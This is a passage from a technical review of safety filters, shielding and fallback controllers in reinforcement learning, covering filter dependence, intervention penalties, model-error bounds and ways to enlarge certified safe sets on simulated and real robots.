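Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

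They trained a fallback beforehand and used it in two filters. A shielding filter simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and checked whether the robot came to a standstill. The other filter instead relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. The task policy learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old data and encourages varied actions. For comparison, they also trained SAC without a filter, ending each episode at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected amount of violation. They ran each method five times with different random seeds.

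The shielding filter prevented every violation during training in both tasks. The filter that relied on the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The filtered policies ended with returns at least as high as the unfiltered ones. In the circle task, the learner behind the shielding filter learned much faster and reached a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed drives an unfiltered learner into the wall, so a filter prevents many wasted attempts. In the goal task, the direct route was often clear, and the filter had less to prevent.

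The unfiltered learners could in principle have found the policy that earned the higher return on the circle, so they had probably settled on a worse one. The higher return therefore does not show that filtering raises the optimum. The comparison also leaves out the fallback's own training, which took two million steps according to the extended version, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task policy. This extra training matters less if engineers reuse the fallback for many tasks on the same machine.

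*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small grid worlds with slippery ground and lava. Shielded agents reached a high reward early with few accidents. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

### What happens when the filter is removed

The theorem covers only the policy and the filter together. If a car is so close to a wall that braking is the only safe action, proposing to accelerate earns the same reward as proposing to brake, because the filter brakes either way. A policy that always proposes to accelerate there can therefore be optimal with the filter and still crash when the filter is removed.

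Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, looked for this kind of dependence in 880 trained agents, with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training method. In the main task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and falls as the spacecraft approaches.

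They tested four types of filter. Two were switching filters, which intervene as shielding does, and two were minimal-correction filters, which intervene as barrier filters do. In each pair, one filter used a formula for the safe set and the other used rollouts of the fallback. Some agents lost 0.001 of reward for each step on which the filter intervened, while docking earned a reward of 1.

The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from data its current policy produces. Each agent made 100 test runs with the filter and 100 without it.

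| Filter during training | Penalty | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Violations per run without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, formula | no | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, formula | yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, rollouts | no | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switching, rollouts | yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Minimal correction, formula | no | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Minimal correction, formula | yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
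| Minimal correction, rollouts | no | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Minimal correction, rollouts | yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

When Hamilton and colleagues removed the rollout-based switching filter, success fell from 92 to 34 per cent for agents trained without a penalty for interventions, and from 73 to 46 per cent for agents trained with one. In three dimensions, penalised agents with the same type of filter showed no dependence on it, docking in 89 per cent of runs with the filter and 92 per cent without it. Unpenalised agents docked in only 50 per cent of runs with the filter and 44 per cent without it. Some agents became dependent on the filter while others with the same training but a different random seed did not.

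An agent can depend on the filter even if its success rate barely drops without it. The agents in the first row docked almost as often without the filter, but they broke the speed limit about 155 times per run. They had learned to dock but not to keep to the speed limit, which the filter had enforced during training.

The differences between filter types are less certain than they appear in the table. Alongside each type, Hamilton and colleagues trained agents with no filter and a penalty for violations. The filter type played no part in this training, yet these agents' success without a filter ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. Chance could therefore explain gaps of about 20 points between filter types, but it could hardly explain a fall from 96 to 19 per cent.

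### Why the type of filter matters

Hamilton and colleagues judged the formula-based switching filter the best for training. They suggest that switching filters, which intervene only at the last moment, give the learner more varied data. In the earlier example, a car is 35 m from a wall at 20 m/s, and its fallback brakes at 8 m/s². The barrier filter requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the learner proposes braking at 3 m/s², holding its speed or accelerating at 2 m/s², the filter replaces each action with braking at 4 m/s², so the learner sees the same result every time. A shielding filter that checks very often would allow all three actions, and the learner would see a different result from each.

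This explanation fits the training curves. Agents with switching filters needed fewer samples to reach a high return, while agents with minimal-correction filters succeeded at docking earlier but collected less reward. However, Hamilton and colleagues did not measure how varied the data were.

A filter can also make a task almost impossible. In three-dimensional docking, the rollout-based minimal-correction filter intervened at almost every step, and agents trained behind it docked in only 3 per cent of runs. Agents trained without a filter, but with a penalty for violations, docked in 80 per cent of runs when tested without one and in 3 per cent when this filter was active. More training would not have helped much, because the filter interfered whatever the policy proposed.

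### Telling the learner about interventions

In the car example, the learner cannot tell from the results that accelerating was a worse proposal than braking slightly too gently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It particularly affects algorithms that improve a policy in small steps by working out which small change to the action would earn more. If all unsafe proposals in a region earn the same, no small change looks better than another. Suppose the best action is to brake at 5 m/s², but the policy proposes holding the car's speed. The filter makes the car brake at 4 m/s², and small changes to the proposal have no effect, so the policy may never find the better action.

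This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' result. Markgraf and colleagues likewise prove that the best return is the same whether the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy. Aliasing affects how easily an algorithm finds the optimum. Inaccurate reward estimates can even help it do so, because their errors may give the flat region a slope.

A penalty for interventions removes the flat region if it grows with the size of the correction. A common choice is

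$$\text{penalty} = \alpha\, \|a - \pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x, a)\|^2$$

where a is the proposed action and α sets the weight of the penalty. For the car, with α = 1 and a constant penalty of 1 for comparison, the penalties are:

| Proposal | What the car does | Constant penalty | Penalty that grows with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 3 m/s² | brakes at 4 m/s² | 1 | 1 |
| Hold speed | brakes at 4 m/s² | 1 | 16 |
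| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | brakes at 4 m/s² | 1 | 36 |

With the constant penalty, the learner finds out that all three proposals were unsafe but not which was closest to being safe. The growing penalty also indicates which direction is safer. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none.

In theory, a penalty need not change the best policy, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. In practice, a heavy penalty can make the learner too cautious. If the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more and the learner's proposals vary randomly by up to 1 m/s² around its target, it has to aim for 5 m/s² to avoid every penalty. In *FAITH*, doubling the maximum penalty left safety unchanged but slightly lowered the return.

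Engineers can also build the filter into the policy and calculate how the corrected action changes with the proposal. This requires a differentiable filter, and aliasing remains, because small changes to an unsafe proposal may not change the corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues found aliasing more harmful in this arrangement than when the filter was part of the environment, but with a suitable penalty, building the filter into the policy performed as well or better in a range of tasks.

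Another approach is to record the action the machine carried out instead of the one the policy proposed. When Hamilton and colleagues tried this, their PPO agents docked in at most 3 per cent of runs. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum for 200 steps, PPO agents trained this way let the pendulum fall after 65 steps on average without the filter, while the other PPO agents kept it up for all 200.

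Hamilton and colleagues think the interventions kept these agents from exploring alternatives. PPO also assumes that the recorded actions came from its own policy. If the policy proposes to accelerate but the algorithm records that it braked, the algorithm learns that braking worked but gets no direct sign that the proposal was bad. The proposals can then drift. In two-dimensional docking with the formula-based switching filter, the average correction was 12.8, compared with 0.9 for agents whose training data contained their own proposals. In these units, the limit on thrust in each direction is 1.

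In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) require on-policy algorithms such as PPO to record the action the policy proposed before the filter corrected it. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from another policy's data, may record the corrected action and treat the filter as an expert. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, SAC agents that recorded corrected actions did as well as the others.

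### Penalties and safe starts on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues separated three changes to training: filtering the actions with a predictive safety filter, penalising the filter's corrections, and starting each episode in a state from which the filter can find an escape. They trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO to follow a figure of eight. The permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would break the limits.

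Filtering removed nearly all violations during training. The safe starts made the policy learn much faster, and the penalty raised the return and made the flight smoother. All three together gave the best return, out of a possible 250. The table compares policies tested with and without the filter.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
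| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a light penalty, the policies depended almost completely on the filter. At α = 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, and less than 2 per cent below the highest return. At α = 100, the return fell further. Even the heavily penalised policies broke some limits without the filter, so a good return does not justify removing it.

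The advantage over the best unfiltered policy was only about 2 per cent, well within the variation between runs. With filtered actions and safe starts, the policy reached 80 per cent of its final return in a tenth of the practice runs that standard training needed. The filter's calculations made each training step take about five times as long, but this matters little on real hardware, where practice is the main expense.

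Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real drone with the filter on. The return was 264 for the policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for constraint violations, 312 for a policy trained with only the penalty, and 316 for the best policy trained with the filter. Most of the improvement therefore did not require filtering during training, but the penalty-only policy violated the constraints in 14 per cent of its training steps, compared with 6 per cent for the best filtered policy.

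### Removing the shield from training

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save computation and communication but leave the machine uncorrected for longer. Their shield predicts the state at the next update. If that state would exceed a safety limit, a fixed linear controller takes over with the shortest possible wait, and the learner loses 100 points of reward.

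They then trained policies without the shield and its penalty:

| Simulated system | Average wait with shield | Average wait without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 0.302 s | 0.310 s |

In the first three systems, policies trained with the shield waited 1.27 to 1.84 times as long as those trained without it. Most of this benefit probably came from training, since the shield intervened in only 0.04 per cent of steps when Haroon and colleagues tested the best cart-pole policy. But they removed the shield and the penalty together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

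The three-dimensional quadrotor waited about as long without the shield, but it tilted roughly twice as much.

Haroon and colleagues also tested replacing the shield with only a penalty for violations, which the algorithm adjusted during training. In the three smaller systems, waits were 21 to 52 per cent shorter than with the shield, and violation rates reached 35 per cent. They argue that a learner with a reliable override can commit to long waits, while one trained with only a penalty has to choose shorter waits to guard against violations. In the three-dimensional quadrotor, the penalty alone worked as well as the shield, with no violations.

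### Why the studies disagree

Hamilton and colleagues, who judged agents mainly by how they performed without a filter, concluded that agents generally did best if they trained without one and were penalised for violations. This seems to conflict with the other studies, but Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place after training, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. In six of Hamilton and colleagues' eight docking comparisons with the filter on, PPO agents trained behind it with a penalty docked more often than those trained with a penalty but no filter.

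The strength of the penalty for interventions explains some of the disagreement about dependence. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, 100 interventions reduced an agent's reward by only 0.1, a tenth of the reward for docking, and they left larger penalties to future work. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that dependence disappeared between penalty weights of α = 1 and α = 10 in their task. The right weight will differ in other tasks because it depends on the size of the rewards and corrections.

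Results also conflict on which learning algorithms suit training behind a filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from a filter than SAC did. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO failed, with an average wait of at most 0.09 seconds, while SAC and another algorithm that reuses old data did well. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the penalties, which were large but rare and so easier to learn from when an algorithm could return to old data. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, and SAC agents docked in at most 11 per cent of runs, however they were trained. Neither result is good evidence that one algorithm is generally better suited to learning behind a filter.

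## What happens when the model used to check the fallback is wrong?

A car approaches a wall at 20 m/s. Its engineers have checked a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s², so the filter lets the learner hold its speed until the wall is 25 m away. But the road is damp, and the car can brake at only 6 m/s². The fallback brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

The proof was correct for the car in the model, which needed 25 m to stop, but the real car needed 33.3 m. Let R̂ be the recoverable set that engineers compute from their model, and R the true one. At 20 m/s, every distance from 25 m up to 33.3 m is in R̂ but not in R, so the filter allows states from which the fallback will fail. An overly cautious braking estimate, such as 5 m/s², would only have reduced the set of states the learner could explore. Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can only come from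 the assumptions engineers make when they formulate the problem.

### Where the errors come from

A model can be wrong about the machine, its surroundings or its current state, and the filter can also react too late. In the table, the speedometer always shows 20 m/s and the model assumes braking at 8 m/s².

| Source of error | Example | Distance the car really needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25 m |
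| Dynamics | the tyres deliver 6 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| Disturbance beyond the assumed bound | a downhill slope takes 1 m/s² off the braking | 28.6 m |
| Sensing | the true speed is 21 m/s | 27.6 m |
| Delay | the brakes engage 0.2 s late | 29 m |
| All four | | 48.3 m |

Each error removes states from R while R̂ stays the same. Together, the errors add about 5 m more to the stopping distance than the sum of their separate effects, because each extra metre per second adds more distance when braking is weaker.

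### Planning for the worst case

If engineers know a limit for each error, they can require the fallback to succeed even when all the errors reach their limits. They can allow for delay by starting the rollout from the state in which the brakes will engage. For noisy sensors, Koller and colleagues suggest starting the prediction from a region that is certain to contain the true state, instead of a single point.

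This protects the machine but shrinks R̂. With all four allowances, a car 25 m from the wall may show no more than 13.8 m/s on its speedometer, compared with 20 m/s under the original model. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe the dilemma in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Wide error bounds restrict the learner and can leave no recoverable states, but narrow ones may not contain the real error, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

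### Bounds learned from data

Engineers can instead estimate the error from measurements, often with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near earlier measurements and large far from them. If g is the unknown part of the dynamics, z a state and action, μ(z) the prediction and σ(z) its standard deviation, the filter relies on

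$$|g(z) - \mu(z)| \le \beta\, \sigma(z).$$

The confidence factor β sets how wide the bounds are. The model is calibrated if bounds like these contain the truth as often as they are supposed to. For a Gaussian process, the theory that Koller and colleagues use requires

$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda \sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

after n measurements. B limits how complex g can be, λ is the size of the measurement noise, γ_n is the most information that n measurements could give about g, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, for example, β is 2.3 when γ_n is 5 and 4.0 when γ_n is 50. The engineers need to know B in advance, although it describes a function that they have not yet learned.

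In their experiments, Koller and colleagues used a fixed β of 2 instead. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this covers about 95 per cent of them. But a four-step return of a pendulum with two state variables depends on eight predictions. If their errors were independent, all eight would stay within the bounds only 69 per cent of the time.

The risk of an accident was probably much lower than this suggests, because many errors do no harm and the ellipsoids overestimate the uncertainty in other ways. The factor was adequate for the simulated cart, which never failed when it had a return path, but this doesn't show it would be adequate for another machine.

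### A shield that learns its own model

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses a Gaussian process to run a shielding filter without knowing the dynamics. Instead of a single simulated path, each rollout of N steps produces a sequence of ellipsoids E₁, …, E_N, which allow for disturbances, sensor noise and gaps in the data. The switching rule is

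$$\pi_{\mathrm{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{task}}(x) & \text{if } E_1, \dots, E_N \subseteq C \text{ and } E_N \subseteq T, \\ \pi_{\mathrm{fb}}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where C is the constraint set and T the terminal safe set. The learner improves its policy mostly by practising inside the learned model, where a crash does no damage.

If each check wrongly approves an action with probability at most ε, the machine stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kε. With ε = 0.0001, that is at least 98 per cent for 200 steps and 90 per cent for 1,000. Testing for such a small risk with random simulations would be slow. If the fallback failed once in 10,000 attempts, a filter would have to simulate about 46,000 returns for a 99 per cent chance of a failure to occur among them. Goodall calculates the ellipsoids with formulas instead.

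The guarantee holds only if the fallback keeps the machine inside T, the Gaussian process is calibrated, and the predicted states closely follow a normal distribution. Goodall tested the last condition with 5,000 samples per step. The cart-pole predictions mostly passed, but in the obstacle tasks the distributions were measurably skewed at every step from the 12th to the 20th. A test with that many samples can detect very slight skew, but a guarantee about one case in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where a small departure can matter. The tolerance also applies to each ellipsoid separately, so the chance of leaving at least one of 20 could be up to 20 times as large. The bound does not appear to allow for this.

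Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks: two with a cart-pole, one with a car in a valley, four with obstacles, two with a speed limit, and one with a hopping robot. At the end of training, the estimated probability of a safe run was 1.000 in all ten, averaged over five training runs. Two methods that only discourage violations scored lower in most tasks. Model predictive shielding and an extension of it also scored 1.000, but Goodall gave them the exact dynamics and removed the disturbances and noise. Among the methods that scored 1.000, Goodall's shield had the highest or joint-highest return in seven tasks.

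These scores describe the end of training, so they don't count violations during it. Goodall reports temporary violations early on, before the model was well calibrated, which is when a learner most needs protection. The fallbacks also came from the simulator's own equations, so only the filter had to learn the dynamics. For the hopping robot, T was so small that the shield intervened at every step. The learner never controlled the robot, so the perfect score reflects the fallback's ability to keep it upright.

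Computing time could also be a problem on hardware, because a real cart-pole, unlike a simulated one, can't be paused during the check. With 1,000 measurements, checking a 20-step return for the cart-pole took 1.7 seconds.

### Retreating when the model fails

A filter can also check for signs that its model is wrong. Fisac and colleagues do this with a fallback computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. As before, J(x) is the worst-case margin that this fallback can preserve from state x. At each state, a Gaussian process gives an interval D̂(x) that should contain the model error d(x) with 95 per cent probability.

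Engineers usually assume that the interval is correct everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that much less is enough:

$$d(x) \in \hat{D}(x) \text{ whenever } J(x) = \alpha \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \{x : J(x) \ge \alpha\} \text{ is invariant under the fallback}$$

for any α ≥ 0. Suppose the car's model is right in every state with exactly 5 m to spare after stopping. To get any closer to danger, the car would have to pass through one of those states, and there the fallback can stop the margin from shrinking. The model may then be wrong nearer the wall without causing a crash.

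The filter would ideally calculate the probability that such a protective boundary exists between the present state and danger. This takes too much computation for many robots, so Fisac and colleagues also give a simpler test, which uses the probability that the interval is correct at the present state:

$$\lambda(x) = \Pr\left(d(x) \in \hat{D}(x) \mid \text{all measurements so far}\right)$$

The learner keeps control only if J(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀. Suppose the interval runs from −1 to 1 m/s², and λ starts at 0.95. New measurements move the best estimate of the error from 0 to 0.8 m/s² without changing its standard deviation. The probability that the true error lies in the interval falls to about 0.65. If λ₀ is 0.8, the fallback takes over, even if the machine is far from the edge of R̂.

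When the fallback takes over, it chooses the action that should increase the margin fastest, rather than the smallest sufficient correction. This gives the machine more room for error if the model is less accurate than expected. The simpler test guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the margin will not shrink at that moment.

Fisac and colleagues tried this on a real quadrotor that was learning to follow a path up and down. In one test, a small fan on the floor, aimed sideways and slightly upwards, created a disturbance that the model did not include. The airflow was strongest near the ground, and the quadrotor's corrections to stay level affected its vertical motion. Without the check, it hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch, climbed away and avoided the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. The fallback was the same throughout the test.

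This is direct evidence from hardware, but it covers only one disturbance and a system with two state variables. The quadrotor also met the airflow gradually and had calmer air above it. The check would not have saved the car on the damp road. Fisac and colleagues assume that the model error depends on the state and not on the action, but the car's model error depends on how hard it brakes. The car can brake gently many times without revealing how little grip it has left, and by the time full braking exposes the error, it is already too close to the wall.

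### How data enlarge the certified set

Measurements can also show that a fallback is better than the engineers assumed. Suppose the car's fallback always brakes fully, and the road really allows 6.5 m/s². As the learner collects data on hard braking, the range of plausible decelerations narrows:

| Plausible deceleration | Distance required at 20 m/s | Highest speed allowed 25 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
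| 5 to 8 m/s² | 40 m | 15.8 m/s |
| 5.8 to 7.2 m/s² | 34.5 m | 17.0 m/s |
| 6.3 to 6.7 m/s² | 31.7 m | 17.7 m/s |
| exactly 6.5 m/s² | 30.8 m | 18.0 m/s |

The fallback and its true recoverable set R never change. As R̂ grows towards R, the learner may visit more states, but R̂ can't safely grow beyond R. Data can't remove truly random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, so the filter must always leave some room for them.

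Better data also made longer return paths more useful during Koller and colleagues' pendulum experiment, because the predicted ellipsoids shrank while the fallback stayed fixed.

Too little data can instead make a model overconfident. In another flight, Fisac and colleagues started with an error bound of ±1.5 m/s² and replaced it after ten seconds with one learned from the flight. Computing the new safe set took about two seconds. The set was too large because the model was based on too few measurements. The quadrotor soon measured errors close to the new bound, and the confidence check kept it away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a third set, between the first two in size, and the quadrotor resumed its path with no more interventions of this kind. The computer recalculated the fallback along with each set, so the flight doesn't show how much better data would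 help a fixed fallback.

To handle more state variables, Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, replace the grid with rollouts of a safety policy that they train beforehand. They assume that the uncertainty concerns a few physical quantities, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. The filter simulates the policy once for each plausible value p and keeps the worst result:

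$$\hat{h}(x) = \min_{p \in P}\; \min_{0 \le k \le H} h(x_k^p)$$

Here P is the current set of plausible values of p, H the length of the rollout, h the margin to the constraints, and x_k^p the state predicted after k steps if the true value is p. If the policy's actions stay the same, ĥ cannot fall as measurements rule out values and P shrinks. In practice, the policy also takes the latest estimate of p as an input, so its actions can change.

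In one simulation, a car moved at 2.0 m/s, but the speed in its model was set to 1.8 m/s. A filter that used the model's speed turned the car too late, and it hit an obstacle, while a filter that allowed for speeds from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s avoided the collision. In another run, a filter that kept this wide range turned the car away so early that it missed its goal, but one that narrowed the range as it measured the speed let the car reach the goal.

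Shih and colleagues then compared the updated filter with one that used a fixed, inaccurate model, in 200 simulated trials per setting. The table shows how often the robot avoided the obstacle when it started in a difficult position and the model error could be large.

| Simulated robot | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 27.5% | 39.5% |
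| Arm with three links and damping | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

The updates helped in every case, but the undamped three-link arm still failed in most trials. A better estimate of the mass cannot make up for a poorly trained safety policy. The trials also included noise that the method does not model. The method's proof covers only the length of the rollout, because it does not require the policy to end in a terminal safe set.

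Data help most if they cover what the machine does in an emergency. A learner that drives a car gently may collect thousands of measurements without finding out how well the car brakes at full strength. Engineers can collect the missing data by having the car brake fully from time to time where it has plenty of room.

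## Can the fallback be improved while learning goes on?

Engineers can enlarge the region a fallback protects while learning continues, as long as they keep the verified fallback and only add to it. A fixed fallback limits the learner throughout, because it can't use better data to improve, for example by braking harder. But if engineers replace the fallback during learning, the machine may be in a state where only the old fallback could have kept it safe.

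This can happen even if the new fallback is better overall. Suppose engineers replace the braking fallback from the earlier example with the swerve, which needs less distance at high speeds. A car moving at 10 m/s, 8 m from an obstacle, could have braked in 6.25 m, but the swerve needs 10 m, so the car no longer has a fallback that works.

### Keeping the old fallback and adding a new one

Let S₀ be a region that engineers verified before learning, together with a fallback that keeps the machine safe from every state in it. A new fallback π₁ may take over outside S₀ only where a check shows that it brings the machine into S₀ within H steps without leaving the constraint set C. The enlarged region can then serve as the target for the next fallback:

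$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \{x : \pi_{n+1} \text{ brings the machine from } x \text{ into } S_n \text{ within } H \text{ steps, staying in } C\}$$

In the added part, the machine follows the new fallback until it enters Sₙ, then switches to the older one. Every state on the way also belongs to Sₙ₊₁, because the machine can reach Sₙ from there in fewer steps. The enlarged region is therefore controlled invariant and contains the old region.

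Nobody has to prove that the new fallback works everywhere, which is also true of the network that Yun and colleagues train in advance. Unlike that network, the new fallback continues to train during the task.

To keep the region of recoverable states from shrinking, engineers must save every fallback that some part of it depends on. When a neural network fallback keeps learning, it overwrites its earlier versions, and the region loses any state from which only an unsaved earlier version could recover.

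### Training a fallback behind fixed ones

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) train an additional fallback while fixed ones protect the machine, a method they call a reinforcement learning backup shield. Each fixed fallback has its own small terminal safe set. The new fallback is a neural network that hands over smoothly to a fixed controller as the machine approaches one of these sets.

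At every step the filter simulates all the fallbacks, including the network, and calculates the room h_j that each one has left, as other backup barrier filters do. Rabiee and Safari use smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, which err on the cautious side. The filter then averages the actions of the fallbacks that have more room than a small reserve ε:

$$u_{\mathrm{blend}} = \frac{\sum_j (h_j - \epsilon)\, \pi_j(x)}{\sum_j (h_j - \epsilon)} \qquad \text{over all } j \text{ with } h_j > \epsilon$$

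Suppose one fallback would brake at 8 m/s² and has 0.3 of room above the reserve, while another would brake at 4 m/s² and has 0.1. The blend brakes at 7 m/s², closer to the first fallback because it has more room.

When there is plenty of room, the filter works like an ordinary backup barrier filter. As the room shrinks, or the barrier condition becomes harder to satisfy, the action shifts gradually towards the blend. When the room runs down to the reserve, a single fallback takes over. This step is essential because a blend of a left and a right swerve may steer straight at the obstacle.

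The network learns from the simulated paths. Every state and action on a path receives the same reward, the room h_j calculated for that path, so the network learns to leave as much room as possible. The filter has to simulate the fixed fallbacks anyway, so their paths provide extra training data without further simulation. Since the task policy determines where the machine goes, the network trains mostly in the places that matter for the task.

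The test system was a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque, whose state consisted of its angle and angular velocity. One fixed fallback brought the pendulum upright and the other to the horizontal. The task policy earned the most reward by holding the pendulum still at 0.8 radians (46 degrees) from upright, a state from which neither fixed fallback could recover in time. After 100 episodes, the region protected by the network had grown to include this state. Rabiee and Safari show the growth in a plot but don't give its size.

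An unprotected learner broke the constraints several times. With the two fixed fallbacks, the learner never broke them, with or without the network, and it earned a higher return with the network. This clearly shows that a learner can gain access to a better state during training. The case is an easy one, however, because it has two state variables, exactly known dynamics and no disturbances.

The algorithm updates the network only between episodes, and the safety proof applies to the version used during each episode. An update could make the network worse in some places, so the part of the region it protects may shrink, although the part that the fixed fallbacks protect cannot. Each episode therefore has to start where a fixed fallback or the current version of the network would succeed. This is simple to arrange in a simulation, but a real machine that can't be reset would have to return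 to a terminal safe set before each update.

### Storing verified paths as new targets

Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, leave the fallback unchanged and store the paths that the filter has verified. This removes a limit that comes from short rollouts. With two-second rollouts, for example, the car that brakes at 8 m/s² may not exceed 16 m/s. Suppose the filter has stored a path on which the car brakes from 16 m/s to rest. From 32 m/s, two seconds of braking slow the car to 16 m/s. If that state lies on the stored path, the filter can verify that the car can stop, even though no single rollout covers the whole stop.

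A rollout almost never ends exactly on a stored path, so the method surrounds the path with a chain of overlapping balls in the state space. The fallback must carry every state in one ball into the next. All balls must lie inside C, and the last must also lie inside the terminal safe set T or a ball from an older chain.

The machine must not slip out of the stored region between two balls either. If r is the radius of a ball and δ the time until the next one, the next radius has to satisfy

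$$r_{\mathrm{next}}^2 \ge (1 + 2\mu\delta)\, r^2 + d^2 + 2re.$$

The distance between the two centres is d, and e is the part of the displacement between them that the velocity at the first centre doesn't account for. μ limits how fast nearby paths separate under the fallback, and it is negative where they converge. A fallback that draws nearby paths together therefore allows larger balls far from T.

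Closer spacing also protects more states, but it takes more memory. For example, μ and e are zero on a straight path of length 1 at constant speed, if neighbouring paths stay parallel. If the last ball on that path has a radius of 0.2, the first can have a radius of 0.173 with 100 steps between them and 0.197 with 1,000.

While the machine runs, the algorithm looks for chains that the task will need:

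1. It simulates the task controller for one rollout length ahead.
2. From states along this path, it simulates the fallback and checks whether each rollout ends in T or a stored ball.
3. If a rollout ends elsewhere, it keeps following the fallback from that endpoint until the path enters the known region or a computing limit runs out.
4. It places balls along the extra stretch and stores them only if they pass all the conditions.

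Uzun and Daş prove that the fallback keeps the machine inside the union of T and the stored balls, and brings it from any ball to T in finite time. Adding a chain never removes states from this region. They also prove that a suitable chain always exists if the fallback's path stays strictly inside C and ends in the interior of the known region. The filter's optimisation problem always has a solution, and the machine stays safe as chains are added.

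In their simulation, a quadrotor with six state variables had to descend through a slot one metre wide to a height of 0 m. The fallback flew it back up to hover at 12 m, and rollouts lasted 5 seconds. Without memory, the filter stopped the descent at 8.64 m. As the algorithm added three sets of chains, the lowest height at which the quadrotor could safely be at rest fell to 5.33 m, then 2.36 m and finally −0.49 m, so it reached the goal height.

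An ordinary backup barrier filter also reached the goal with 10-second rollouts, so the memory made the check faster but wasn't needed to keep the quadrotor out of states that the fallback could not handle. A 5-second rollout took 1.2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 2.5 for a 10-second one. Searching the 6,229 stored balls and solving the larger optimisation problem added back at most 0.5 milliseconds. These times exclude the search for new chains, which may take up to 5 seconds of computation per update. Uzun and Daş used an exact model and a hand-designed task controller, so the simulation doesn't show how a learner would respond to the growing region.

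Storing paths in memory helps when a fallback could recover but needs longer than the rollout lasts. Training a new fallback can also let the learner reach states from which the old one would fail no matter how much time it had. Engineers could combine the two methods, since any fallback can use a stored path as its target.

### Choosing a fallback to suit the situation

If engineers have verified several fallbacks in advance, they can improve the protection during operation by choosing between them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Whether a fallback can bring the robot back depends on how sharply the path bends, so they compute a separate recoverable set A_k for each narrow range k of curvatures. While the robot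 drives, the filter estimates which ranges the path ahead will cover and requires the state to lie in all the corresponding sets:

$$A_{\mathrm{now}} = \bigcap_{k \text{ ahead}} A_k$$

On a gentle bend, this set can be much larger than one that has to cover every possible bend.

The robot has two fallbacks that use the same steering method, one driving at 1.0 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. The slower one recovers from more states, while the faster one usually returns to the path sooner. The task controller stays in control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the filter may switch from the slower fallback to the faster one once the faster one could recover from the predicted state.

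Jäger and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs for each arrangement, with a fault that reversed the task controller's steering:

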